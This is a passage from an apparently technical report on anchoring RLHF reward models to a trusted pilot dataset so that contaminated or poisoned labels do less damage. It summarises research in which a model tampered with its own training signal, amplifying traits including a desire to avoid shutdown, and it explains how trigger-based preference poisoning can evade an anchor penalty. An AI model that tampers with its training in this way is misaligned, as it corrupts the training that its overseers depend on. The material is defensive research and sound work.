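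Checks like these can remove many people. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed an attention check designed to be simple and visible, even though the researchers had filtered participants beforehand, run several trial rounds and offered a bonus for passing. Two language models passed the same check, so a pass does not show that a person was answering. Other tools are better at detecting AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that a checker from Prolific, a company that recruits study participants, caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The test covered only five AI systems, and its lead author works for Prolific.

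Golden questions are a less conspicuous check. They look like ordinary comparisons, but the developer already knows the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* provides a statistical model for them, in which a number θ between 0 and 1 describes how committed a labeller is. In one version, the labeller judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. If careful labellers prefer the first response with probability p, this labeller picks it with probability

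θp + (1 − θ)/2.

In another version, θ multiplies the reward gap before the logistic function converts it into a probability. In both versions, the developer estimates θ from the answers to the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

The formula shows why golden questions need clear answers. On a question that a careful labeller (θ = 1) answers correctly 95% of the time, a careless one with θ = 0.6 is right 77% of the time. If the bonus requires at least 18 correct answers out of 20, the careful labeller has a 92% chance of earning it and the careless one 13%. On a close comparison with p = 0.7, the careful labeller is right 70% of the time and the careless one 62%, so 20 such questions would barely distinguish them.

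Labellers who know about the test may also do just enough work to pass it. When they do, the uncertainty about who passes falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions, whereas it would fall exponentially in n if their effort were fixed. Going from 100 questions to 400 therefore reduces the uncertainty by little more than half.

The paper finds golden questions by picking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of six datasets, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. In an experiment with 90 labellers, wrong answers to these questions predicted poor work elsewhere better than wrong answers to explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". But a pilot should be independent of suspect data, and an existing reward model may have learned from such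 data. If the model confidently prefers flattering answers, some of the golden questions will reward labellers for preferring them too. The paper suggests having experts filter the questions, and a developer of a pilot should treat this step as essential.

### Expert review and repeated comparisons

Golden questions cannot cover the close comparisons that carry most information about the reward. For those, a developer can have an expert label some of the same pairs and measure agreement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate that a labeller with commitment η, the same quantity as θ above, agrees with an expert with probability

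1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2),

where p_e is the probability that the expert prefers the first response. If both probabilities are 70%, a fully committed labeller agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on 40% of items agrees 55% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a developer would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per person to tell good labellers from poor ones with reasonable confidence. At that rate, the experts might as well label the pilot themselves, which for 1,000 comparisons may be feasible.

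Liu and colleagues prefer to show labellers some of the same pairs twice. In their model, the two answers agree with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ now measures how often even a committed labeller answers arbitrarily. With δ = 0.2, the committed labeller repeats their earlier answer 90% of the time and the one who guesses on 40% of items does so 74% of the time, a difference that is much easier to detect.

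This advantage depends on why preferences are split 70 to 30. If 70% of people consistently prefer the first response and 30% consistently prefer the second, repeated items work well. If each person instead picks the first response 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, their two answers to the same item agree only 58% of the time, and repetition does no better than an expert. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that the second case is at least partly realistic.

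None of these checks can reliably detect a consistent bias. In the models of Liu and colleagues and of the golden-questions paper, careless labellers only add noise, so the models do not include a labeller who always picks the longer response. Such a labeller is perfectly self-consistent and passes golden questions whenever the longer answer is also the right one. A strategic labeller can also pass by answering honestly where everyone agrees and exaggerating elsewhere.

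### When honest labels teach the wrong lesson

The most serious objection to anchoring is that the pilot may already be contaminated, even if every label in it is honest. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can happen when the responses come from the model in training. A comparison records which response was better but not why. If the model's better responses also share some unwanted trait, people will pick them for their quality, and the reward model can learn to reward the trait.

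To test this, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to tie quality to a harmless trait. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model learned to give, with equal probability, either an accurate and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful and harmful one that did not. They then ran the usual RLHF. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF, and another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, they paired the best and worst responses as a comparison.

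In 41.21% of these comparisons, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it chose the version without the word 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the version with "AI" the higher score in 76.9% of similar matched pairs, and scored it 0.61 higher on average over all the pairs.

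Training a policy on this reward model raised the share of responses that mentioned "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00, and direct preference optimisation on the same comparisons had the same effect. Hahm and colleagues also tried best-of-16 selection, which generates 16 responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. This raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60. Best-of-n selection also amplified all nine other traits they tested, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a desire to avoid being switched off.

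People made the same choices as GPT-4.1. Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 workers through Prolific and asked each to pick the best and worst of four responses to each of 50 prompts. They dropped seven prompts for which someone had chosen the same response as both best and worst, leaving 993 across all workers. Only the best response mentioned "AI" in 36.05% of these, and only the worst did in 1.31%. The workers were following the instructions, so better screening would not have changed the result.

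The experiment exaggerates the link between quality and the trait, since the responses without "AI" often told users to do harmful things. When responses with the trait were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection still raised its frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%, but there was no increase when the two kinds were about equally good. In another test, Hahm and colleagues mixed comparisons favouring the trait into ordinary HH-RLHF data. A 5% share, which would be 50 comparisons in a pilot of 1,000, was enough to amplify the trait about as much as the original tampered data did. It is still unknown whether such links arise naturally in ordinary training, and how strong they would be.

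A contaminated reward model causes only part of the problem. Hahm and colleagues used four independent reward models, all of which preferred matched responses without "AI". Best-of-n selection with these models still amplified the trait, because the responses that contained it were better. Even a perfect r_ref would not prevent this. In the opposite test, they used a reward learned from the tampered comparisons to train two models that had no link between quality and the trait. The trait's frequency rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A cleaner pilot could avoid these increases, but they are much smaller than the rise to 100% in the original experiment.

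### What the tested remedies cost

Hahm and colleagues tested three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist misleading features. They measured quality by win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to the original model's, counting ties as half. A win rate of 0.5 means no improvement.

| Reward model | Approach | Highest share of responses with the trait | Win rate |
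|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | discards information that does not help to predict preferences | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | averages the parameters of several reward models | 1.00 | above 0.9 |

The two methods that limited the trait also lost most of the improvement in quality, as one would expect if they reduced the reward's overall influence without separating quality from the trait.

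Repeating the RLHF cycle had a similar drawback. After each round, Hahm and colleagues collected new comparisons on responses from the best policy so far, added them to the old ones and refitted the reward model. Soon nearly all new responses mentioned "AI", so the new comparisons contained almost no information about it. The share of comparisons in which only the preferred response had the trait fell from 41% in the first round to 17% in the fifth. By then the amplification was much weaker, but quality also improved more slowly.

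Detection is not yet reliable either. Hahm and colleagues looked for prompts whose responses fell into two distinct clusters with different rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for an ordinary one. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but more than half of them did not contain it. A developer could use the test to decide which pilot responses to read, but not to certify that a pilot is free of tampering.

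Anchoring to a pilot like this would preserve the unwanted preference. A clean pilot therefore depends on the choice of responses as well as on honest labels. Zhao makes a related point, describing preference optimisation as a problem of statistical design first and of optimisation second.

The matched pairs in Hahm and colleagues' study suggest a possible better design. GPT-4.1's rankings of the tampered model's responses trained the reward model to favour "AI", but GPT-4.1 ranked against the word when the two responses were otherwise similar. A pilot could include such pairs for any trait the developer suspects, and could draw its responses from several models so that quality and style are less likely to be correlated. Nobody has tested whether adding matched pairs to a pilot would correct the reward. The pairs would also help only with traits someone thought to check, and only for the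 kinds of response that existed when the developer collected the pilot.

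## Adding the anchor to training on later data

After fixing the reference reward, the developer trains the final reward on the later comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. The developer can measure that movement in several ways, some of which protect better against contaminated labels than others.

### The anchored loss

For comparison i, let g_i(θ) be the gap between the rewards of the first and second responses when the reward model has parameters θ. Let the label y_i be 1 if the labeller preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss on one comparison is

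ℓ(y, g) = −y log σ(g) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(g)).

This is the loss from the first section, written so that it also accepts labels between 0 and 1. The anchored loss is

J(θ) = (1/n1) Σ ℓ(y_i, g_i(θ)) + λ · D(θ, θ_ref),

where θ_ref stands for the parameters of the reference reward and D measures the distance from it. At λ = 0 the reference plays no part in the loss, and as λ grows the solution approaches r_ref. The next section discusses how to choose λ.

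The first term is an average, so the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on the number of later comparisons. Some papers use a sum instead, so a developer with 9,000 later comparisons would have to divide such a paper's λ by 9,000 to get the same balance here.

Training then works as follows.

1. Fit the reference reward to the pilot with mild regularisation, and freeze it.
2. Choose a distance. If it compares the two rewards on particular pairs of responses, choose those pairs and store the reference's gaps on them.
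3. Start the final reward model from the reference's parameters.
4. Take a batch of later comparisons and compute the average logistic loss. Compute the distance from the reference, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower the total, and repeat the previous step until it stops falling.
6. Check which gaps have moved furthest from the reference and read some of those responses. Then train the policy on the final reward, with the usual penalty for drift.

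### Distance between parameters

The simplest choice for D is half the squared distance between the two sets of parameters, which makes the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖². It requires only a stored copy of the reference's parameters. It also suits a linear reward (a weighted sum of known features). The reward gap between two responses is then θᵀd, where d is the difference in their features, so it differs from the reference's gap by at most ‖θ − θ_ref‖ · ‖d‖.

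In a large network, the size of a change in the parameters is a poor guide to how much the rewards change. In many common designs, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it changes the parameters a lot but leaves every output the same. Other changes of the same size could reverse many rankings.

*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compared changes in parameters with changes in outputs in image classifiers. The parameters of three networks with different random starting points kept moving apart, although their outputs followed almost the same path early in training. From one epoch to the next, larger changes in the parameters mostly went with smaller changes in the outputs. The parameters' distance from their starting point, which an anchor penalises, was a better guide to how far the outputs had moved.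 But this relationship still changed during training, so a given λ would not set a fixed limit on how far the reward can move.

### Distance between reward gaps

A more direct approach is to choose m pairs of responses, which we can call anchor pairs, and penalise changes in their gaps:

D = (1/2m) Σ (g_j(θ) − g_j(θ_ref))².

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels, so this penalty responds only to changes that comparisons could reveal. The reference supplies the target, so the anchor pairs don't need labels. A developer can use pilot pairs, later pairs or new pairs that nobody has compared.

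The reference is most reliable on pairs like those in the pilot. On new kinds of response, its score gaps are extrapolations, so penalising departures from them would preserve guesses. But if the penalty excludes these responses, it won't limit the effect of later labels on their scores. The developer could include them with a smaller weight.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent, which suggests that the penalty can require little computation. But this is the average distance, and a few hundred pairs could easily include no examples of a rare kind of prompt on which the reward has changed completely.

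### Distance between preference probabilities

The third option compares the predicted preferences. Let p_ref = σ(g(θ_ref)) be the probability, according to the reference, that a labeller prefers the first response, and let p = σ(g(θ)) be the same probability under the new reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL(p_ref ‖ p) = ℓ(p_ref, g) − H(p_ref).

The second term, H, is the entropy of the reference's prediction. It doesn't depend on the new reward, so it has no effect on training. The penalty is therefore equivalent to the ordinary logistic loss with p_ref in place of the label.

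If the anchor pairs are the later pairs themselves, each pair contributes ℓ(y, g) + λℓ(p_ref, g). Collecting the terms gives

−(y + λp_ref) log σ(g) − (1 − y + λ(1 − p_ref)) log(1 − σ(g)).

The two coefficients add up to 1 + λ, so

ℓ(y, g) + λℓ(p_ref, g) = (1 + λ) · ℓ((y + λp_ref) / (1 + λ), g).

The anchor replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the reference's prediction. If the reference gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred and λ is 1, a label for the first response becomes 0.85 and a label for the second becomes 0.35. When λ is above 2.5, even a label for the second response becomes a value above 0.5. A developer can implement this anchor by editing the dataset, without changing the training code.

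Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation*, used the same identity for image classification. They trained a model on a small clean dataset and mixed its predictions with noisy labels from a photo-sharing site. They proved that the best mixture is closer to the truth, on average, than either the labels or the predictions alone. The proof requires the errors in the labels and the predictions to be independent and their product to average to zero. These conditions fail if pilot labellers and later labellers share a bias.

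Li and colleagues also compare their method with two older ones. Label smoothing mixes each label with a uniform guess, which for comparisons would mean anchoring to equal preference for both options. Bootstrapping mixes each label with the prediction of the model being trained, which has already learned from the noisy labels and so tends to repeat their errors. To avoid this problem, r_ref has to come from the pilot alone and stay frozen.

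This form of anchoring softens every label by the same rule, whether or not the label is suspect. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a few clean labels to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be wrong, and corrects the loss accordingly.

### The same λ gives different anchors

The gap penalty and the probability penalty can lead to quite different rewards. In the running example, careful labellers prefer the first response 70% of the time, and contamination lowers this to 42% in the later data. Assume that the pilot estimated the gap correctly, at 0.85, and that the model is flexible enough to fit this pair separately. The gap penalty then gives the gap at which

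σ(g) − 0.42 + λ(g − 0.85) = 0,

and the probability penalty gives the gap that corresponds to a preference rate of (0.42 + 0.70λ) / (1 + λ).

| Anchor strength λ | Final gap with the gap penalty | Final gap with the probability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

For small movements, the probability penalty is about p_ref(1 − p_ref) times the gap penalty, or 0.21 times in this case, so its λ must be about five times as large for the same effect.

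The two penalties also respond differently to an exaggerated reference. Suppose the pilot wrongly produced a gap of 6.9, a predicted preference of 99.9%, and the later labels are uncontaminated and favour the first response 70% of the time. The gap penalty with λ = 0.2 gives a final gap of 5.4. The probability penalty with λ = 1, which had a similar effect in the table, gives 1.7. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the pull of the probability penalty levels off as the reference gap grows, while the pull of the gap penalty keeps increasing. The probability penalty is the safer default because reward models fitted to small pilots tend to exaggerate gaps.

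For a model this flexible, the anchor also limits the effect of contamination. Corrupting a share ε of the labels on a pair changes the observed preference rate by at most ε, so it changes the fitted rate by at most ε / (1 + λ). With 20% of labels corrupt and λ = 1, the fitted rate moves by at most 10 percentage points.

### How far flipped labels can move a linear reward

Real reward models share parameters across pairs, so a corrupt label on one pair affects others. For a linear reward with the parameter penalty, we can still limit the total effect.

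The gradient of the loss on comparison i is (σ(θᵀd_i) − y_i) d_i. Flipping the label from 1 to 0 changes the gradient by exactly d_i, and flipping it from 0 to 1 changes it by −d_i. These changes don't depend on the current parameters, because the term σ(θᵀd_i) cancels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this for linear rewards and for a related class of policies in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, and use it to work out which labels an attacker should flip.

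Let B be the length of the longest feature difference in the data. Flipping a share ε of the later labels changes the average gradient by some fixed vector v whose length is at most εB. The anchor limits how far the solution must move to compensate. It adds λ to the curvature of the loss in every direction, which makes the loss λ-strongly convex. This means that for any two sets of parameters θ1 and θ2,

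(∇J(θ2) − ∇J(θ1))ᵀ(θ2 − θ1) ≥ λ‖θ2 − θ1‖².

Take θ1 as the solution with the original labels and θ2 as the solution with the flipped ones. The gradient of the original loss is zero at θ1, and at θ2 it is −v, since adding v has to make it zero. The left side is therefore −vᵀ(θ2 − θ1), which is at most εB‖θ2 − θ1‖. Dividing both sides by λ‖θ2 − θ1‖ gives

‖θ2 − θ1‖ ≤ εB/λ.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves the general form of this result to limit how much one person's data can affect a trained model. If an attacker can replace whole comparisons rather than only flip labels, each replacement can change that comparison's gradient by up to 2B, so the limit doubles to 2εB/λ.

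A second limit holds even if every later label is corrupt. Each comparison's gradient has a length below B, because σ(θᵀd_i) and y_i differ by less than 1. At the solution, the average of these gradients must exactly balance the pull of the anchor, λ(θ − θ_ref). Therefore

‖θ − θ_ref‖ ≤ B/λ.

We can check both limits on a single pair whose feature difference is 1, with λ = 0.5. In the first section's example, a source that always picks the second response supplies one in five later labels. This flips the 20% × 70% = 14% of later labels that would otherwise have favoured the first, so the first limit is 0.14 / 0.5 = 0.28. The gap falls by 0.20, from 0.85 to 0.65, whereas it would fall by 0.61 without an anchor. If instead every later label favours the second response, the second limit is 2. The gap would fall without limit if there were no anchor. With the anchor it falls by 0.95, to −0.10,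 which is still enough to reverse the ranking.

Neither limit depends on the number of later comparisons, so collecting more contaminated data does not weaken the protection as long as ε stays the same. But the first limit bounds the distance from the solution that clean later labels would have produced with the same anchor. It does not include the pilot's error, which matters more when the anchor is stronger.

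The first limit also implies that an attacker must flip at least a share λδ/B of the labels to move the parameters by a distance δ. They usually need to flip more, because this share can be enough only if the flips all push in the same direction. If 100 flipped comparisons have feature differences of length B at right angles to one another, their combined push is only 10B rather than 100B. A dataset with many near-duplicate comparisons is easier to attack, because flipping them pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction. Yang and colleagues derive a condition that also covers partly aligned flips and can certify that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed.

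### What fails for deep networks

These proofs need a linear reward. In a neural network, flipping a label changes the gradient by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. That difference changes as the network trains, so there may be no useful value of B. The loss is also no longer convex, so the anchor guarantees a unique solution only if λ is large enough to overcome all the negative curvature. Otherwise, changing a few labels could lead training to a very different solution.

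Experiments with deep reward models show effects that the linear analysis would miss. Wu found that reward models trained with half the labels randomly swapped scored responses partly by length, although an ideal fit would give every response to a prompt the same score. The correlation between length and reward was 0.39, up from 0.16 with clean labels. An anchor would at least give the network a better basis than length for scoring responses.

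A weaker limit does survive. If the final reward model starts from the reference, the penalty is zero at the start and the total loss is just the reference's average loss on the later labels, L(r_ref). Suppose training ends with a total no higher than that, which the developer can check on the full dataset. The logistic loss is never negative, so the penalty alone cannot exceed L(r_ref) either. With the gap penalty, this gives

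average squared change in the anchor pairs' gaps ≤ 2L(r_ref) / λ.

The argument doesn't require convexity or a linear reward, but the limit is loose. In the example with a later preference rate of 42%, L(r_ref) is 0.85, so at λ = 1 the limit on the typical change is √1.7, or about 1.3, while the actual change is 0.23. After training, the developer can measure the change on the anchor pairs instead of relying on the limit.

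The larger problem is that the average change can stay small even when one pair changes a lot. With 1,000 anchor pairs, a single pair could move by up to 32 times the typical limit if the others didn't move. The penalty also doesn't directly protect responses outside the anchor pairs. This matters for poisoning attacks like those of Fu and colleagues, which changed a model's behaviour only in circumstances the attacker had chosen. If none of the anchor pairs contains the attacker's trigger, the network may learn the poisoned preference with almost no increase in the penalty.

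### From the reward to the policy

Even a reliable limit on the reward's error does not limit what the policy does. Yang and colleagues point out that the result of training on a poisoned reward also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the drift penalty and the kind of policy.

Under the first section's formula for the ideal policy, an error of 0.20 in the reward gap between two responses changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.2 when the drift penalty has strength β = 1 and by a factor of 7.4 when β = 0.1. A guarantee about the trained policy would require a limit on the error for every response the policy might produce, including the unusual ones that training tends to find. It would also require knowing that training comes close to the ideal policy, which reinforcement learning with a large network does not ensure.

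### Keeping the pilot in the training data

There is an obvious alternative to anchoring. The developer could keep the pilot comparisons in the training set and give them extra weight, minimising

L_later(θ) + w · L_pilot(θ),

where each term is an average. With 1,000 pilot and 9,000 later comparisons, w = 1/9 treats all comparisons equally. At w = 1, each pilot comparison counts nine times as much as a later one.

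Close to the pilot solution, this is almost the same as anchoring. We can expand the pilot loss around θ_ref:

L_pilot(θ) ≈ L_pilot(θ_ref) + ∇L_pilot(θ_ref)ᵀ(θ − θ_ref) + ½(θ − θ_ref)ᵀF(θ − θ_ref).

The first term is a constant. The second is zero, because θ_ref minimises the pilot loss. For a linear reward, the matrix F in the third term is the pilot's Fisher information divided by n0. Giving the pilot a weight w therefore agrees, to second order, with using the penalty

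(λ/2)(θ − θ_ref)ᵀF(θ − θ_ref), with λ = w.

If the developer regularised the pilot fit, the same argument applies to the pilot loss plus the regularisation term, whose curvature then joins F.

This weighting largely solves a problem from the previous section, where 990 pilot pairs differed in accuracy and only 10 in warmth. The Fisher-weighted penalty is 99 times stronger for accuracy than for warmth, so the later data can determine the weight on warmth.

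The quadratic approximation is good for moderate changes. For a pair with a pilot preference of 70%, lowering the gap by 0.20 raises the pilot loss by 0.0042, which matches the quadratic formula. Lowering it by 1.17, to −0.32, raises the loss by 0.159, while the formula gives 0.144. Lowering it by 5.85 raises the loss by 2.90, while the formula gives 3.59, so a quadratic anchor penalizes extreme changes more than the pilot loss does.

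Huszár (2017) uses the same expansion in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* to explain elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method for training a network on one task after another without forgetting the first. The number of entries in the full matrix F is the square of the number of parameters, so the method keeps only the diagonal. This is practical for large networks, but it ignores any relationship between parameters.

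For a linear reward, the match can be exact. *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (Khan and Swaroop, 2021) shows that replacing the old labels with the old model's predictions leaves a linear model's gradient unchanged at every parameter value. For the pilot, the two gradients differ by the average of (p_ref − y)d over the pilot comparisons, which is zero because θ_ref minimises the pilot loss. If the pilot fit is regularised, a matching parameter penalty restores the equality. Using the probability penalty on the pilot pairs is therefore the same as keeping the pilot in the training set with w = λ, so the anchor gives no more protection than that extra weight would.

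The two approaches can differ for a neural network, which can memorise 1,000 heavily weighted labels, including the three in ten that contradict the majority on a 70% pair. The reference's predictions are smoother targets. Benjamin and colleagues compared similar options on eight versions of a handwritten-digit task, learned one after another, with 1,024 stored examples. Penalising changes in the outputs on those examples preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on their labels did. It also beat elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes in parameters, but did not beat another method of that kind.

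Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* that storing old examples often works much better than penalising changes in parameters. Their method stores a small set of artificial examples, chosen to reproduce the curvature of the old loss, and trains the new model to match the old model's predictions on them. With storage equal to 0.3% of the data, it reached 60% accuracy on a large image dataset, compared with 30% for retraining on stored examples and 77.6% for training on everything at once.

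All of these experiments measured forgetting, where the new labels are correct but concern a different task. None included later labels that contradicted the earlier ones. The experiments are good evidence that matching predictions preserves what a model has learned, but they do not show that it limits the effect of contaminated labels.

Giving the pilot data extra weight is a sensible baseline for any test of anchoring, and it is easier to implement. Anchoring has an advantage when the developer can't keep the pilot data or wants to apply the reference to pairs that have no trusted labels. Using both methods at full strength would count the pilot data twice.

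### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but the policy implies reward gaps, as the first section explained. A developer can still fit r_ref to the pilot and use the policy's implied gaps in place of g in the gap or probability penalty. Applying the probability penalty to the later pairs amounts to ordinary direct preference optimisation with softened labels.

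The ordinary method particularly needs something of this kind. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a flexible policy and a dataset in which each response appears only once. The loss keeps falling as the probability of each losing response approaches zero, as long as the winning responses keep some probability above zero. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while giving nearly all its probability to responses outside the dataset. Changing β only changes how quickly this happens.

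Softened labels remove the incentive for infinite gaps. If the reference predicts a 70% chance that the first response is preferred and λ is 1, a label for the first response becomes 0.85, and the best implied gap is 1.7. But this limits only the gap, so the probabilities of both responses could still fall together, with the remainder going to responses outside the dataset.

Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match a reward model's gaps by minimising the squared difference. This is the same as the gap penalty, but it replaces the preference labels instead of being added to their loss. They prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, this method produces the same policy as ideal reinforcement learning on that reward. The pairs need no labels, and the developer can compute the reward model's gaps in advance. In some versions, they also penalise the policy for giving low probability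 to responses that the starting model would produce, which helps keep the probabilities of both responses in a pair from falling.

Another option is to run direct preference optimisation on the pilot, freeze a copy of the resulting policy and penalise later changes from its parameters. For the simple policies that Yang and colleagues study, whose log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features, flipping a label changes the gradient by β times a fixed feature difference. By the earlier argument, the policy's parameters then move by at most εβB/λ. This limit applies without a reward model in between, but it fails for neural policies for the same reasons as before.

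*ADPO* (Anchored Direct Preference Optimization; Wang, 2025) combines softened preferences with an anchor, but the anchor is a reference policy rather than a trusted pilot. In the main simulation, this reference policy is the correct answer plus a little noise, and the "standard" method used for comparison omits the reference policy that direct preference optimisation normally includes. The reported improvements of 38% to 63% are therefore weak evidence about anchoring to an imperfect pilot.

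Developers without a pilot can try to find the bad labels instead. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts a comparison's weight only when the model's prediction differs from the label. In tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained by the ordinary method on clean labels. But with one label per comparison, the method can reliably identify flipped labels only where the reward gap is large, on the order of log n for n comparisons. At a gap of log n, an honest labeller would pick the worse response about once in n comparisons, so a contrary label is probably an error. When the gap is smaller, a contrary label could plausibly reflect honest disagreement. And if the later labels share a consistent bias, a model trained on them will tend to reproduce it, so the affected comparisons will keep their full weight.

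## Choosing how strongly to anchor

The best anchor strength balances random error in the pilot labels against contamination in the later data. It depends mostly on the size of the contamination bias, which cannot be determined from the comparisons alone.

### The best weight for one reward gap

Consider a pair of responses that people compared in both phases. The pilot gives an unbiased estimate of the reward gap, with variance v0. The later data give an independent estimate with variance v1 and contamination bias b. If the final estimate puts weight w on the later data and 1 − w on the pilot, its bias is wb and its variance is (1 − w)²v0 + w²v1. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

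(1 − w)²v0 + w²(v1 + b²).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w* = v0 / (v0 + v1 + b²).

Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the same formula for a company that wants to use data from an old experiment to improve the estimate from a new one. They prove that, at the best weight, even very biased data reduce the error a little, as long as the bias is known. The reduction is a fraction w* of the pilot's own squared error.

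To turn w into an anchor strength, we can approximate the average logistic loss on the later labels by a parabola around its minimum, g1. The curvature is I1 = p1(1 − p1), where p1 is the rate at which later labellers prefer the first response. This is also the Fisher information in one later label. With the gap penalty and a reference gap of g0, training then minimises

(I1/2)(g − g1)² + (λ/2)(g − g0)².

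The solution is g = (I1 g1 + λ g0) / (I1 + λ), so w = I1 / (I1 + λ) and λ = I1(1 − w)/w. For the probability penalty, the developer would divide this λ by p_ref(1 − p_ref).

Suppose careful labellers prefer the first response 70% of the time. The pilot has 100 labels on the pair and the later data has 900, of which 20% are flipped at random. The first response then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of later comparisons. The fitted gap is 0.49 instead of 0.85, so b is −0.36 and b² is 0.128. The pilot variance v0 is 0.0476, as calculated for the reference reward, and v1 is 1 / (900 × 0.2356) = 0.0047. The best weight is 0.0476 / 0.1803 = 0.26, which corresponds to λ = 0.66.

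| Weight on later data | Anchor strength λ | Squared error, 20% flipped | Squared error, later data clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pilot alone) | infinite | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.110 | 0.005 |
| 1 (later data alone) | 0 | 0.133 | 0.005 |

(The values of λ are for the contaminated data. Clean data would need slightly smaller ones for the same weights.)

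Even the best anchor is only moderately better than ignoring the later data, with an error of 0.035 against 0.048. Its main benefit is avoiding the error of 0.133 that comes from trusting those data completely. If the later data are contaminated, any λ above about 0.21 gives a lower error than the pilot alone, and too large a λ at worst returns the pilot's estimate. But if the later data are clean, a weight of 0.26 gives five times the lowest achievable error.

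The weight of 0.91 in the table is what a developer would choose by looking only at sample sizes. We can see what this omits by writing the best λ in terms of the number of labels, with I0 for the information in one pilot label:

λ* = n0 I0 (1/n1 + I1 b²).

In the example, the first term contributes 21/900 = 0.023 and the second contributes 0.63. As later data accumulate, the first term goes to zero but the second doesn't change. A developer who relaxes the anchor because there are now a million later labels is therefore making a mistake, unless there is reason to think the new labels are cleaner.

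The second term is also very sensitive to the amount of contamination. The best λ is 0.06 with 5% of labels flipped, 0.18 with 10%, and 1.4 with 30%. A rough guess at the flip rate can easily make λ several times too large or too small.

### Contamination and genuine change look the same

Now suppose that the later labellers include a group that was missing from the pilot, and that nobody flipped any labels. The new group supplies 20% of the later labels and prefers the first response only 30% of the time. The first response wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of later comparisons, as before.

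If the designer wants the reward to reflect everyone in the later group, the correct gap is 0.49 and the pilot is biased. An anchor with w = 0.26 then gives a squared error of 0.095, compared with 0.005 for the later data alone. The same would be true if the original labellers had sincerely changed their minds and now preferred the first response 62% of the time.

More comparisons can't show which of these happened. The pilot shows 70% and the later data show 62% in every case, so a method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer each time. The correct answers are 0.36 apart, so the method will be wrong by at least 0.18 in at least one case.

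Researchers have proved similar results for distributed learning, in which many participants, some possibly malicious, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), the server cannot tell whether a strange update comes from an attacker, and should be ignored, or from an honest participant with unusual data that would improve the model. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error that holds however long training runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses an argument like the one above. It constructs two problems with different solutions for which the server receives the same combined update, so any method must fail on at least one.

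The size of the unavoidable error depends on how much honest participants differ. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), earlier work found that with f malicious participants out of n, the minimum error in the simplest case is proportional to

G² f / (n − 2f),

where G measures the disagreement among the honest ones. If they all have the same data, G is zero and this error disappears. Going from 10% malicious participants to 20% makes it 2.7 times as large. The formula doesn't transfer directly to preference labels, since it concerns gradients and has no trusted pilot. But it suggests that robustness is hardest where people sincerely disagree, which is also where a designer would most want to hear from new groups.

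If the developer knows which labeler supplied each label, they can distinguish random flipping by everyone from a minority with its own preferences. But an honest minority can still look the same as a coordinated group of attackers. To tell those apart, the developer has to find out who the labelers are, for example by independently recruiting some members of the new group and having them label under the pilot's conditions.

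### Protection for the designer, privilege for the first labellers

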